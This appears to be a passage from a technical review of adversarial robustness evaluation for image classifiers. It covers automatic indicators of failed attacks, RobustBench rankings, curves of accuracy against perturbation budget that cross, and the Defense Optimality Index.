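Pintor and colleagues built automatic tests for six causes of failure, including two they were the first to identify. Four of the tests check individual runs or gradients, and the other two compare different attacks or models.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or the code returns an error | replace the faulty operation with a smooth approximation |
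| Unstable predictions | the loss varies by at least 10% on average among 100 points very close to the image | average the gradient over random draws |
| Silent success | the run passed through an error but ended on a correct label | return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement | take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | the perturbation fools a substitute model but not the defended one | attack the whole defence |
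| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | change the loss |

They tested the indicators on seven defences whose evaluations were known or suspected to overestimate robustness. At least one indicator triggered for every defence, and none triggered for two sound evaluations that served as controls. Accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks and between 0% and 9% after the suggested fixes. For one ensemble defence, increasing PGD from 10 steps to 100 was enough to reduce accuracy from 48% to zero.

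Switching to a stronger standard attack did not always work as well. On a defence that rejects suspicious images, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 20% with the DLR loss but only 2% with cross-entropy. The defence's scores were often almost equal, which made the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small.

These tests used only 100 images per model and mostly defences already known to be broken, so they are weak evidence about false alarms. The last indicator may produce many false alarms. With Auto-PGD, it triggered for all six additional robust models that Pintor and colleagues examined, on between two and ten of the ten images checked. They conclude that those evaluations are unreliable. But when Xie and colleagues ran a sequence of 17 attacks on robust CIFAR-10 models, the accuracies were at most one point lower than AutoAttack's. An unlimited attack can get stuck far from the original image,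 but this need not affect its result at 8/255.

Later researchers have used the indicators as a routine check. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) applied them to PGD attacks on networks of increasing size and also ran AutoAttack. Running the additional attack is sensible because Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still succeed when no indicator triggers. Carlini and colleagues likewise call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient".

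*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compared 42 encoders, the parts of a model that turn inputs into features, under 10 and 200 steps of PGD. The share of inputs that survived the short attack was almost unrelated to how much further accuracy fell under the long one (a rank correlation of −0.006). A measure of drift taken during the short attack had a correlation of 0.81 with that fall, and 0.88 on a separate set of encoders. An evaluator who can't run long attacks on every model could use this drift measure to choose which models need them most.

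## Can defences be ranked at a single budget?

Defences are usually ranked by their accuracy under attack at one standard budget. This can mislead if two models' curves of accuracy against budget cross, because the ranking then reverses at other budgets. Some curves do cross, and how much this changes a ranking depends mainly on the norm and on how the models were trained.

### How RobustBench orders its models

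RobustBench keeps a separate table for each combination of dataset, norm and budget, and runs AutoAttack on every model at that budget. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model. The tables rank models by best-known robust accuracy, the lowest accuracy any accepted attack has produced.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models in four of these tables in July 2026. The newest model dates from 2024, so the leading results are about two years old.

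| Table | Models | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ranked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | best known |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | best known |
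| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | AutoAttack |

The two AutoAttack figures may be too high. MeanSparse is an operation added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. Adding it to Bartoldson and colleagues' network raised AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would be the top result for CIFAR-10. But RobustBench lists the modified network second, at 73.10%, because Auto-PGD lowered its accuracy further when it used an approximate gradient for the added operation. MeanSparse raised another CIFAR-10 network's AutoAttack accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but accuracy fell to 68.94% under the strongest known attack. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists the original network at 42.67%. With MeanSparse, that network reaches 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the strongest known attack. In all three cases, adapting the attack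 to MeanSparse brought accuracy below that of the original network.

### What a single budget is good for

When papers use the same budget, their results can be compared across years. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, best-known accuracy rose from 44.04% for the defence Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 to 73.71% for the 2024 leader.

Defences must also be tested on the same images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports 62.3% AutoAttack accuracy for a Swin-L network on 1,000 ImageNet images. That is slightly above the highest AutoAttack figure on the leaderboard, where the same network scores lower because it was tested on different images.

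A single budget also makes it easier to challenge a result, because anyone who doubts it can try to lower the reported accuracy at that budget, as happened with MeanSparse. RobustBench argues that attacks designed for one model take a lot of time and cannot be standardised, so it runs AutoAttack on every model and adds results from model-specific attacks where someone has run them.

Saving queries is a weaker argument for using a single budget. AutoAttack can take around 7,000 queries per image to test the most robust models at one budget, whereas the smallest ensemble of minimum-norm attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* traces the whole curve of accuracy against budget with 4,000. In six of eight combinations of norm and dataset, this ensemble still ranked the models in the same order as the ensembles with 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

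### Curves that cross

In their 2019 benchmark, Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of two CIFAR-10 networks changed with the budget. One was PGD-trained, and the other was trained by TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images. The PGD-trained network had the higher clean accuracy, 87.3% against 84.9%. At 8/255, under the basic iterative method, TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3%. It still led at a budget of 0.05, but the PGD-trained network was ahead at 0.15.

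The curves therefore cross at least twice, and a ranking at 8/255 gives the wrong order at both small and large budgets. The reversal at small budgets matters more in practice, because a budget of 0.15 is about 38/255, well beyond the 27/255 at which the balls around differently labelled CIFAR-10 images can start to overlap. Dong and colleagues concluded that researchers should report robustness mainly with curves.

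In a larger test, *Adversarial Frontiers* ran AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models at ten budgets and ranked the models at each. Under ℓ2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places somewhere in the range of budgets. Under ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two.

Counting changes in rank overstates the instability. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the accuracies of the models in ninth to thirteenth place on CIFAR-10 are within 1.6 percentage points of one another. That is 16 of the 1,000 test images, so sampling error alone could reorder these models. The budgets also range from near zero, where the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy, to values so large that many models have close to 0% accuracy.

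Comparing two models directly gives better evidence. The table compares two CIFAR-10 networks, one by Gowal and colleagues and one by Cui and colleagues. The last row gives each network's area under the curve as a percentage of a common reference area, which the next subsection explains.

| | Gowal | Cui |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, all 10,000 test images | 88.74% | 92.16% |
| Best-known accuracy at 8/255, all 10,000 | 66.10% | 67.73% |
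| AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, 1,000 images | 66.5% | 67.8% |
| Area over the whole curve | 87.7 | 83.8 |

Gowal's network is less accurate at zero and at 8/255, yet its area is larger. The curves must cross, and they almost certainly do so beyond 8/255, since a network that trails at both ends of that short range is unlikely to gain so much inside it. (The clean accuracy is for the entry that best matches the tested network. Another of Gowal's large networks, one place lower on the leaderboard, has 91.10% clean accuracy and 65.87% at 8/255, so it also trails Cui's at both budgets.)

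This conflicts with a figure caption in *Adversarial Frontiers*, which describes a pair of ImageNet models as the only observed ℓ∞ case of a reversal beyond the standard budget. The paper's results, combined with the clean accuracies in RobustBench, point to at least three more on CIFAR-10. Gowal's network is also less accurate than one by Wang and colleagues at zero and at 8/255, but has a larger area (87.7 against 83.7). A network by Pang and colleagues is less accurate than one by Xu and colleagues by more than four points at zero and by 2.3 points at 8/255, but has a larger area (81.7 against 79.5).

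### The defence frontier

To rank models without choosing a budget, *Adversarial Frontiers* compares each one with an imaginary best defence. For each test image, it takes the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves, where the distance is the size of the smallest perturbation found to fool that model:

d*(x) = the maximum of d(x; f) over all models f in the pool.

The curve for these distances is the defence frontier. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. Both areas are measured up to the budget where the frontier reaches zero.

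Suppose two models have the following ℓ∞ distances on five images, in units of 1/255.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 4 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 46 |
| Model B | 5 | 30 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 70 |
| Frontier | 12 | 30 | 11 | 10 | 20 | 83 |

The area under a curve equals the mean distance, so the DOI can be computed from the sums of the distances. Model A has a DOI of 46/83, or 55%, and model B has 70/83, or 84%. At 8/255, however, A withstands attacks on four images and B on three. The frontier at this budget is all five images, so neither model reaches it. A model has a DOI of 100% only if it is at least as robust as every other model on every image.

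Ranking the 30 real models by DOI changes the standard order less than the shifts across ten budgets might suggest. The table compares each model's rank under AutoAttack at the standard budget with its rank by DOI, and gives the largest change in rank.

| Norm | CIFAR-10, 20 models | ImageNet, 10 models |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 places | 1 place |
| ℓ2 | 11 places | 1 place |
| ℓ∞ | 2 places | 3 places |

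A CIFAR-10 network by Jiang and colleagues, trained against ℓ1 perturbations, rises from fourteenth to third. A network by Maini and colleagues, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together, rises from sixteenth to seventh. Many of the networks they overtake were trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations. These do well at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 but lose accuracy faster as the budget grows.

Among the four networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations alone, the only change in ranking is a swap between two whose accuracies differ by a single image at the standard budget. At least in this small group, a single budget is therefore a reasonable basis for ranking models trained for the same norm, though it is much less reliable for models trained for different norms.

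### Ranks under other norms

A good rank under one norm often does not carry over to another. The table gives the DOI ranks of six of the 20 CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Rade, first network | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Rade, second network | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Jiang | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Zhong, TRADES version | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
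| Maini | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Rade's two networks make the fairest comparison because both are ResNet-18s from the same research. The one trained against ℓ2 perturbations ranks above the other under every norm except ℓ∞. Zhong's network ranks first under ℓ0 but has zero accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Maini's network was trained against three norms at once but still ranks in the bottom third under ℓ∞.

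The ImageNet ranks are more consistent. Three networks by Singh and colleagues are in the top four under every norm. But all 10 ImageNet models were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, so this comparison leaves out differences in training norm, which seem to cause most of the disagreement on CIFAR-10.

These differences are a bigger problem for a single ranking than the crossing curves. Under ℓ∞, ranking the CIFAR-10 models by the whole curve instead of at the standard budget moved none of them by more than two places. Changing the norm moved Gowal's network by up to 15 places. A user whose attacker could make either a few strong changes or many faint ones needs results for both kinds of attack, and ℓ∞ results can't replace them at any budget.

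### Does the index solve the problem?

The DOI removes the choice of a budget but introduces others, including the choice of which models to pool. Suppose a third model in the example had a distance of 60 on the second image and zero on the rest. The frontier's sum would rise from 83 to 113, and the scores of A and B would fall to 41% and 62%, although neither model had changed. Their order would stay the same because every score is divided by the same number, so the DOI ranks models by mean distance. *Adversarial Frontiers* fixes its pool to keep later scores comparable, but a new model that is more robust than the old frontier could then score above 100% unless the frontier is updated.

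The range of budgets has a larger effect because it can change the models' order. If we measure the areas in the example only up to 8/255, every distance above 8 counts as 8, and Model A leads by 36 to 35. Model B regains the lead only if the range extends beyond 13/255. Its advantage comes from two images with distances of 20 and 30, while Model A has larger distances on the other three.

By default, the DOI's range extends until the last image on the frontier fails. The index therefore gives full weight to budgets at which the correct label may have changed. Attacks at 8/255 already altered some of Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 images so much that they no longer fit their original labels, and larger budgets presumably do this to more images. Raising one image's distance from 20/255 to 30/255 adds as much to the index as raising the distances of ten images from 7.5/255 to 8.5/255,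 but the second improvement matters far more to someone who expects attacks of about 8/255. Gowal's lead over Cui has the same weakness, because it seems to come from budgets above the standard one.

Clean accuracy has comparatively little influence on the area under the curve. Cinà and colleagues object to this influence, but it is reasonable when ranking defences, because misclassifying an unperturbed image is also a failure. However, a model can make up for many such mistakes by being very robust on a few images, as Gowal's network appears to do when compared with Cui's.

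The index's attack pool also lacks a gradient-free attack like AutoAttack's Square Attack, so defences that mask their gradients will score too high. The MeanSparse results show that a single-budget test can fail too, but correcting that failure required a new result at only one budget.

### Choosing a point, a range or a curve

One budget is enough when an outside requirement fixes it, or when the aim is to compare a new model with published ones trained for the same norm. Researchers should always report clean accuracy alongside the result. Two of Gowal and colleagues' large networks rank twelfth and thirteenth on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The higher-ranked one is 0.23 points ahead at 8/255 but 2.36 points behind on clean images, so most users who expect few attacks should prefer the lower-ranked one. Robustness can also reduce clean accuracy by much more. Bunzel calculates that the ImageNet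 leader's clean accuracy is 12.2 points below that of the best ordinary model.

A range of budgets is better when a user knows roughly how large an attack could be but has no reason to pick an exact value. The average accuracy over the range is the area under the accuracy curve from zero to the upper limit, divided by that limit. In the five-image example, the averages from zero to 8/255 are 90% for A and 87.5% for B. The upper limit should reflect what the attacker can do, and people should still be able to recognise the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 is already a generous limit if people must still recognise the images.

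The full curve is most useful for comparing models trained for different norms or budgets, and for finding faults in an evaluation. It can also save computation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, the ℓ∞ curve of Maini's network after 4,000 queries per image was already below the curve of Gowal's network after 12,000. More queries could only lower Maini's curve, so an evaluator could reject that network early. This assumes that the curve for Gowal's network is close to its true robustness, because a stronger attack could lower that curve too.
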